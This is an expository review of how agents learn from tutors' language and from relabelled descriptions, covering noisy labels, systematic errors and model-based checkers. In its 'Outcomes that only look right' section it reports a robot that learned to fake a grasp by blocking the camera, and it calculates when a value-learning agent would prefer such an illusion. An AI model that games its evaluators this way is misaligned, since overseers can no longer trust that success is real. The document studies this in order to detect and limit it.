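Before practising, the learner checks its guess by describing the goal in a sentence of its own. The tutor works out a goal from this sentence and compares it with the one she had in mind. If they match, the learner practises the goal and trains on the result. If they don't, the tutor tries another sentence.

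This check can fail because the learner's reply may also be ambiguous. Suppose the tutor wants the red and striped blocks together and says "put blue next to red". The learner thinks she means the plain blue block and replies "put red next to blue". The reply fits both goals, so there is a nearly even chance that the tutor will think the learner understood her and approve the wrong goal.

Unlike a literal learner, a pragmatic learner changes how it chooses its replies. When the tutor's response shows that an exchange has failed, the learner subtracts 0.1 from the probability of using that reply for that goal, then rescales the probabilities of all the replies for that goal so they sum to 1. For example, it starts with seven equally likely ways to ask for the red and plain blue blocks, each with probability 0.143. If "put blue next to plain" fails once, its probability falls to 0.048.

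The learner also uses these probabilities to interpret the tutor, so after this failure it is less likely to interpret the same words as meaning that goal. In effect, it learns what she is likely to say, although the failure doesn't show whether its guess or its reply caused it.

After a given number of instructions, the literal learner with the naive tutor reached its goals least often. A pedagogical tutor or a pragmatic learner improved results, and having both worked best. Misunderstandings rose steadily for literal learners but levelled off for a pragmatic learner with a pedagogical tutor.

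Literal learners kept having misunderstandings with a pedagogical tutor even though they could understand everything she said, probably because about 63% of the learners' replies fitted more than one goal. The tutor never uses such sentences herself, so she has no good way to interpret them.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested tutors who preferred to mention colour or texture. Literal learners did not benefit from these preferences, but pragmatic learners picked them up and did almost as well as with a pedagogical tutor. The preferences can't have been absolute, because a tutor who mentioned only colours would use the same words for putting the red block next to either blue block, and no learner could infer which goal was meant.

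The experiment is very small, and the pedagogical tutor's method doesn't extend easily. Adding a striped red block would make six pairs of blocks, and for two of those pairs, every allowed sentence also fits another pair. One such pair is the plain red block and the striped blue one. The pedagogical tutor would have no sentence to use for these goals unless she could mention two features of a block.

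The learner also knew from the start which sentences fitted which goals, so it never faced Quine's problem. If it hadn't known the word "striped", hearing "you put striped next to red" once would not have taught it the meaning. A tutor could teach the word by describing two episodes that differ in a single feature. She would say "you put plain next to red" after the arm had put the plain blue block next to the red one, and "you put striped next to red" after it had done the same with the striped blue block. Only one word and one feature of the outcome have changed, so the agent has good reason to connect them.

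### Demonstrations that fit two goals

A demonstration is more like the banana problem, because the learner sees everything that happens but doesn't know which part matters. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) studied this in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*. Suppose a green block and a red block are close together, and a blue one is further away. If the tutor moves the blue block to the green one, it also ends up near the red one, so the learner can't tell which of the two it was supposed to be near. A pedagogical tutor instead moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

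The learner infers the tutor's goal by considering how it would act itself. For each possible goal, it multiplies the probabilities that its own policy would assign to the tutor's actions. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the one with the highest product is the most likely. During training, the tutor applies the same method to her own actions and receives an extra reward when she can infer her goal from them. This teaches her to avoid movements that would suit several goals.

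In 500 situations where two goals could be reached together, the naive tutor's demonstrations for the two goals were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical tutor.

A pragmatic learner in this study gives itself a similar reward for recognising its own goals. The table shows how often learners correctly inferred the tutor's goal and could reach a goal, for 35 goals and different numbers of demonstrations per goal.

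| Tutor and learner | Inferred, 100 demonstrations | Reached, 100 demonstrations | Inferred, 1,000 demonstrations | Reached, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Pedagogical and literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Naive and pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical and pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

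With 100 demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the tutor. With 1,000, the differences were much smaller, especially in reaching goals. Clear teaching therefore matters most when the tutor has little time, as a human tutor probably would.

"Pragmatic" means something different here than in the experiment with sentences. The learner makes its own behaviour easier to interpret and assumes that the tutor acts as the learner itself would, rather than adjusting to the tutor's habits. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other and propose adding one in future work. The tutor also tells the learner whether each guess about her goal is right, whereas an agent that hears only descriptions never gets this confirmation.

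### When the learner is wrong about the tutor

Reasoning about a tutor's choice of words helps only if the learner is roughly right about how she chooses them. Suppose the arm lifts a banana from a table where everything else is yellow too. The arm thinks "zem" is equally likely to mean "banana" or "yellow". It assumes that the tutor uses a word that distinguishes the object from its surroundings 95% of the time, and a word for the shared colour 5% of the time. Each time it hears "zem" in this situation, the odds for "banana" rise 19-fold (0.95/0.05). After three such descriptions, the odds are 6,859 to 1.

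But this tutor likes talking about colours, and "zem" means yellow. When the arm lifts a lemon from the same table, she says "zem" again. If the arm allows a 1% chance that she would call a lemon a banana by mistake, each lemon moves the odds towards "yellow" by a factor of only 0.05/0.01, or 5. The arm needs six lemons to undo the effect of three bananas.

A learner that thought the tutor was equally likely to name the fruit or the colour would have learned nothing from the bananas, but after one lemon it would have favoured "yellow" by 50 to 1. If "zem" had meant banana and the tutor had chosen her words as the first learner expected, the first learner would have been 95% sure of the right answer after one episode, while this second learner would still have been undecided. Assuming that the tutor is helpful therefore saves time if she is, but if the assumption is wrong, the learner's mistakes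 are much harder to correct.

People often teach in ways that help learners tell possible meanings apart. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) asked ten people to teach a simulated robot to build walls out of blocks. One participant, after using only cubes as examples of blocks, brought over a cylinder and explained that some blocks are not cubes. Another built a blue wall, named it, scattered the pieces and said "This is not a blue wall." This showed that not every collection of blue blocks counts as a blue wall.

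The participants also taught very differently. One finished in 46 turns of conversation and another took 223. Some gave many more examples of ideas they had already introduced, while others mainly introduced ideas and tested them. A single built-in model of how people teach would therefore fit some of these tutors better than others. The study can't show which style works best, because a researcher played the robot and followed a script in which one example was usually enough to learn a word.

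An agent could instead estimate each tutor's habits from words it already knows. If it knows "red" and "cup", it can count how often the tutor mentions the colour when it lifts a red cup from among other red things. If she does so in 18 episodes out of 20, the assumption that she mentions a shared colour only 5% of the time is clearly wrong, and the agent can correct it before interpreting "zem". A beginner that knows no words cannot do this, so it would do better to keep considering several meanings until it has lifted something other than a banana.

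The agent could also check its understanding with the tutor, as some of Ramaraj and colleagues' participants checked the robot's. One of them built a wall and asked, "Is this a wall?" An arm unsure about "zem" could lift a lemon and ask whether that was a zem. This takes a moment of the tutor's time, but her answer doesn't depend on which words she would have chosen unprompted.

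## Wrong and inconsistent descriptions

A tutor's descriptions can be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose a robot arm lifts a green cup and the tutor says "you lifted the blue cup". If she misspoke, her later descriptions will mostly correct the mistake, but if she calls every cup of that shade blue, they will repeat it. Her descriptions can also be inconsistent without being wrong. If she says "you lifted the green cup" one day and "you raised the green cup" the next, both are correct, but the agent may treat them as different goals.

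### Random errors

HIGhER, the grid-world agent of Cideron and colleagues, learns from its successes how to describe its failures. Its early descriptions contain many mistakes, so Cideron and colleagues tested how accurate the descriptions need to be. They corrupted correct descriptions so that each of an object's four attributes, such as its colour, was wrong half the time. The agent still performed 80% as well as it did with perfect descriptions.

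If the errors were independent, only one description in 16 was entirely right. The agent could still learn because the errors were spread across different wrong words. Suppose there are six colours and a wrong colour is equally likely to be any of the other five. The tutor then calls a red ball "red" 50% of the time and uses each other colour word 10% of the time. "Red" stays the most common label until the error rate reaches about 83%, when all six words are equally common. The limit is lower when there are fewer alternatives. For an attribute with only two values, such as large and small, an error rate of 50% removes all the information.

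The result also depends on what reward a wrongly labelled episode received. Cideron and colleagues write that the agent relabels an episode with a positive reward, which suggests that fetching a blue ball described as red counted as a success at fetching a red one. But *ETHER* (2023), which builds on HIGhER, points out that HIGhER relies on an oracle, a function that always correctly identifies which descriptions are valid for a state, to find the successes that train its describer. If the oracle also scored the relabelled episodes in the noise test, every wrongly labelled episode would have received a reward of 0 and become a correct negative example. The agent would have lost useful data but learned nothing false, and the 80% would be much less impressive.

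Even if wrong labels did count as successes, the true rewards for the original instructions would have helped. Suppose an untrained agent plays 3,600 episodes, with each combination of requested and fetched colour occurring 100 times. It stores each failure twice, once under the original instruction and once under a new label that gives the wrong colour half the time. The table shows what it has then stored under "fetch the red ball".

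| Ball fetched | Episodes with their true reward | Relabelled episodes, all with reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 successes | 250 | 1 |
| Blue | 100 failures | 50 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns values from these episodes would prefer the red ball. Even at an error rate of 83%, when the labels carry no information, the average for blue would rise only to 0.45. An agent that only imitated the relabelled episodes would fetch the red ball half the time at the lower error rate and one time in six at the higher one. The robustness that Cideron and colleagues measured may therefore depend a good deal on the true rewards, which an agent taught only by descriptions doesn't receive.

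A describer that learns from the agent's own successes may also make systematic errors. If an arm has succeeded only at "lift the red cup", its describer has seen only that sentence and may apply it to every cup. *ETHER* also reports that without early successes, HIGhER does no better than the standard algorithm it extends. ETHER's method starts with a game in which one network describes images and another has to identify them. The networks develop an artificial language, which the method then aligns with the words in the instructions. This lets the agent describe failures as well as successes.

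### Errors that always go the same way

Suppose the tutor calls teal cups green, but the people who later make requests call them blue. The arm will bring these people the wrong cup whether or not the tutor is using "green" wrongly, which philosophers can debate as they do Kripke's examples.

More data doesn't help with this kind of error. The table shows how often an agent that follows the majority of the tutor's descriptions would get a cup's colour wrong if the tutor chooses between two colour words.

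| Descriptions of cups of this shade | She is wrong 20% of the time | She is wrong 60% of the time | She is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% | 100% |

When 60% of the descriptions are wrong, the agent does worse as it hears more of them. A few descriptions might leave it with the right word by luck, but a large number almost certainly won't.

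Suppose shades run from 0 for blue to 100 for green, and users switch from "blue" to "green" at 50. If the tutor also switches at 50 but uses the wrong word a fifth of the time, a classifier trained on her descriptions gives "green" a score that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and still crosses 0.5 at shade 50. If she is consistent but switches at 40, the score crosses 0.5 at 40, and more of her descriptions would make that boundary more precise without moving it to 50.

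This error affects only cups between 40 and 50, so a test with clearly blue and clearly green cups would miss it. To find it, a researcher would have to ask the users about borderline shades, and would need to know in advance that usage differs for colour words.

A second tutor who switches at 50 would help only if she gave enough of the descriptions. If she gave 30% of them, the tutors would still call teal cups "green" 70% of the time, and the classifier would keep the first tutor's boundary. The agent could learn both boundaries if each description came with the tutor's name. It would then have to work out which tutor a new user talks like, perhaps by asking the user about one teal cup.

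### Outcomes that only look right

An agent can also cause the tutor's mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. With this method, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added lines to the scene to help people judge depth. These people compared clips rather than describing them, but a tutor watching the same video could easily have said "you grasped the object".

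How much damage such a description does depends on how the agent learns from it. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts, an arm lifts a cup 100 times and just moves its gripper in front of the cup 10 times. The tutor says "you lifted the cup" after all 110. An agent that imitates these episodes will move its gripper in front of the cup instead of lifting it in about 9% of its attempts. Further rounds of imitation leave that share about the same, because the tutor describes both outcomes the same way.

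An agent that learns values looks for the quickest way to get the description. If the illusion takes three steps and a real lift takes ten, their values with a discount factor of 0.9 are 0.81 and 0.39, so the agent will stop lifting the cup.

The difference is even larger if the illusion fools the tutor only 60% of the time. Imitation then produces the illusion in under 6% of attempts, and each further round multiplies its odds by 0.6, so it gradually disappears. The value-learning agent still prefers the illusion, because 0.6 × 0.81 is about 0.49. It would switch to real lifts only if the illusion fooled the tutor less than about 48% of the time. An agent that explores might also find gripper positions that fool her more often, whereas an imitator mostly repeats the positions it reached by accident.

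Using imitation to avoid this problem can lower the success rate, though. Xu and colleagues adapted the imitation method of Zhang and colleagues to their simulated robots, and after 20 training steps it succeeded 1.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning without relabelling reached 22.8%, and their method, which combines reinforcement learning with relabelling, reached 29.1%.

Their method probably limits the danger in two ways. The task that people want keeps its own reward, from the simulator or a person. Each relabelled instruction comes from a new failure, so a movement that the model wrongly judges to match a sentence earns a reward only when that sentence comes up again. An agent that practises "lift the cup" for weeks with a single learned reward function has neither protection.

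### Different words for the same outcome

People vary their wording even when they agree about what happened. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), Lynch and Sermanet collected recordings of people steering a simulated robot without set tasks. People then watched short clips and, for each one, wrote an instruction that it would have satisfied. Less than 1% of the data needed a written instruction, because the agent could also learn from clips whose goal was an image.

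Lynch, Wahid and colleagues used human descriptions on a much larger scale in *Interactive Language* (2022). They trained a real robot on hundreds of thousands of recordings with descriptions, and estimated that it succeeded 93.5% of the time on a set of 87,000 different instructions. Many of those instructions are for different tasks, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of varied wording, but it does show that a robot can learn from human sentences without a fixed vocabulary. In both projects, however, people had steered the robot, so most clips showed deliberate actions, which are easier to describe than a beginner's failed attempts.

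Chan and colleagues measured the effect of wording more directly by giving their agent instructions with synonyms that the tutor had never used. The synonyms cut its success on familiar instructions from 80% to 66%. On instructions it had not trained on, it succeeded 62% of the time with synonyms.

This tested users who talk differently from the tutor. It doesn't show what happens when the tutor varies her own words during training. The closest evidence on that is the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, whose word-reading agent learned faster when they reworded its instructions in many ways.

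In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (2005), Hudson Kam and Newport taught adults and children a made-up language in which a small grammatical word accompanied nouns only some of the time, with no pattern. Adults tended to reproduce the inconsistency, while children more often turned it into a consistent rule.

Learning methods differ in the same way. An agent that imitates its episodes reproduces the tutor's proportions, as the adults did, while one that always chooses the outcome the tutor is most likely to describe with a word turns a tendency into a rule, as the children did. The second method removes random slips, but if the tutor calls teal cups green 60% of the time, the agent will always treat them as green. The comparison is limited because Hudson Kam and Newport studied how people spoke, not how they carried out requests.

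### How current systems check a model's descriptions

A vision-language model acting as the tutor can describe things that never happened, and it usually produces some description even if the robot did nothing. Röder and colleagues avoided the second problem by relabelling only episodes in which their simulated arm touched the wrong object, which the simulator could detect. On a real robot, the model has to infer this from video.

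Xu and colleagues therefore ask their model whether the robot made contact before they accept a description. They prompt it to look for fingers closing around an object, an object moving or a shadow changing, and to answer "Nothing" if it sees none of these. The same model then compares the first and last frames of the attempt with the new instruction and scores the attempt as yes, no or unsure. In this second prompt, they warn that a plausible story is not evidence and that a cup on top of a container is not in it.

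Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the resulting labels were correct, but several of their tests show that the labels matter:

- Removing the list of objects, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option slowed learning in each case.
- Rewording the original instruction, without describing what the robot did, helped only slightly. So did letting the model score attempts at the original instruction.
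- Random rewards also gained little, so the benefit did not come merely from having some attempts score higher than others.
- The robot that learned to close a microwave eventually succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts and left everything else the same, it succeeded 0% of the time.

The last result is compatible with HIGhER's tolerance of noise because shuffling is a more severe test. In HIGhER's test, each attribute was still right half the time, so the correct word could appear more often than any other. After shuffling, an instruction has almost no connection with the movements it accompanies.

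Xu and colleagues collect attempts in groups of eight, subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score and divide by the spread. If the model wrongly outputs yes for all eight, every attempt ends up at zero and the robot learns nothing from the mistake. The mistake does harm only if the model makes it for some attempts and not others.

The same arithmetic can undo the "unsure" option. An unsure answer scores 0.5 so that the robot doesn't treat it as a definite success. But if one attempt scores 0.5 and the other seven score 0, dividing by the spread gives the first attempt about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1. The lower score makes a difference only when the group also contains a yes, or when a separate filter discards the group because its average is so low. The "unsure" option still helped overall.

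*AgentHER* includes a human check of the labels, which Xu and colleagues don't provide. GPT-4o-mini writes the new request for a software agent's failed run and rates its own confidence, and a different language model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the request against the record of the run. Three doctoral students then judged, by majority vote, whether each run was a correct and complete response to its new request. The table shows the share of accepted labels that the students rejected, and how well a small model did on 200 unseen website tasks after training on the data.

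| Training data | Wrong labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, with a different model as checker | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Same model as describer and checker | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| No checker | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No initial screening of failed runs | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Requests assigned at random | – | 20.4% |
| Successful runs only | – | 17.8% |

The differences between the first three rows are small. On 200 tasks, half a percentage point is one task. Their error rates correspond to 4 wrong labels out of 137, about 6 out of 142 and 10 out of 169. The single-model version also used Qwen to write the requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an independent checker. The minimum confidence made a clearer difference, but it also removed good labels. The students considered 12 of 31 rejected labels valid.

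Checking also discards correct labels. If every label that passed both models had also passed the first alone, the checker removed 6 wrong labels and 26 right ones from the sample. Relabelling 3,000 failed runs cost only $2.98, including $1.20 for the checker.

Surprisingly, training on runs labeled with random requests did better than training on successful runs alone, so about 2.6 of the 8.7 points that the full system gained may have little to do with accurate labels. A run on a website may teach a model how to search and click even when the request paired with it is wrong. The microwave robot got no such benefit from shuffled labels, so how much label accuracy matters seems to depend on what the agent still has to learn.

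In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, the system Φ-Nav scores generated directions with CLIP, a model that measures how well images and text match, instead of using a yes-or-no check or a second language model. A vision-language model first writes directions for the route that an agent took through a building, with one human-written example to imitate. CLIP then compares the whole text with the whole route, and each landmark in the text, such as a mirror or a kitchen counter, with individual views along the route. The average of the two scores determines how strongly the agent learns from that route, so doubtful directions count for less but are never discarded entirely.

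Φ-Nav raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%. Giving every route the same weight led to 59.1% success with a weight of 0.1 and 58.6% with a weight of 1. But the scores averaged about 0.32, and the paper doesn't give a result for a fixed weight near that value, so some of the improvement may come from a better average weight rather than from telling good directions from bad ones. Leaving out the landmarks lowered success to 61.2%, which is better evidence that the content of the score matters.

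With a describer of 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, Φ-Nav reached only 58.1%, barely better than with no relabelling. But Xu and colleagues kept most of their gain when they replaced a describer of 235 billion parameters with one of 30 billion, so beyond a certain size, a larger describer may add little. On a second dataset, where directions averaged about 120 words instead of 32, Φ-Nav gained only about one percentage point. The Φ-Nav paper suggests that long routes are harder to describe accurately.

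### What a checker with the same blind spots can catch

Suppose a describer produces 1,000 labels, of which 60 are wrong, and a checker rejects 80% of the wrong ones. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the describer's, 12 wrong labels remain. But suppose half of the 60 come from a weakness that both models share, such as confusing a cup in front of a bowl with a cup inside it. The checker accepts all 30 of these and misses 6 of the others, so 36 remain. Adding a second checker with the same weakness would only reduce the total to about 31. The remaining errors would also look the most reliable, because all the models agree on them.

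*AgentHER* calculates that with 97.1% of labels correct, training on them helps on average unless a wrong label does more than 33 times as much harm as a right one does good. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Thirty unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out, but thirty labels that all describe a cup in front of the bowl as "in the bowl" teach the agent one false meaning.

A checker can catch some errors even if it shares the describer's weaknesses or is the same model. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second query can catch a mistake that the model would not usually make. The checker can also receive different information. Xu and colleagues give the describer the robot's original task, which might bias it towards describing an attempt at that task, but they give the checker only the new instruction. In AgentHER, the describer works from a summary of the run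 and the checker from the full record, so the checker can catch factual errors in the summary. Judging one specific claim may also be easier than describing a video from scratch.

A second query can't recover information that neither model is given. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the describer relabelled an attempt to put a wine bottle in a bowl as pouring the bottle's contents into the bowl. They include it as a reminder that the model's descriptions can still contain made-up details. If the bottle is opaque, the first and last frames can't show whether anything came out, so the checker can at best answer "unsure".

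Two different models can also make the same mistake. In an example from *AgentHER*, a user wanted a list of open issues in a software project that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, selected the 8 with recent updates and reported that none were out of date. The user presumably wanted the other 3. The describer rewrote the request as one for a list of all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates, and both models accepted this description because the run had retrieved all 11. But the agent's final answer, as the paper summarises it, gave a count of 8 and no list. The models seem to have judged what the agent found rather than what it told the user. A model trained on this example would learn to answer a request for a list with an incomplete count.

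AgentHER also accepts some labels that its checker has not reviewed. According to its published algorithm, if no attempt at relabelling passes both models, the system can keep a request that the describer rated just below the minimum confidence. The checker receives only requests above that minimum.

Φ-Nav's landmark score compares nouns with images, so "left at the mirror" gets the same landmark score as "right at the mirror". Only the comparison of the whole text with the whole route could detect the difference. The score can also be low for accurate directions. In one of the paper's examples, a route without distinctive landmarks scored 0.22, while a route past a large mirror to a kitchen counter scored 0.53. An agent that learns with these weights practises less in plain corridors, even if the directions were accurate.

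For a robot arm, the most useful check may be one that doesn't rely on the same camera. A force sensor in the gripper can show whether the gripper is holding an object or is only in front of it, and a second camera at the side can show whether a cup is in a bowl or behind it. Neither can show whether a teal cup counts as green, so the researcher needs to ask people who talk like the eventual users.

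Human checks are most informative on labels the models agree about, but checking is slow. At AgentHER's error rate, a person would have to read about 34 accepted labels to find one wrong one. A researcher could plant errors instead of waiting for the describer to make them. She could take videos in which the cup is known to end up beside the bowl, propose the label "put the cup in the bowl", and count how often the checker accepts it. Repeating this for colours, for left and right, and for objects hidden behind the gripper would show which mistakes the checker misses.
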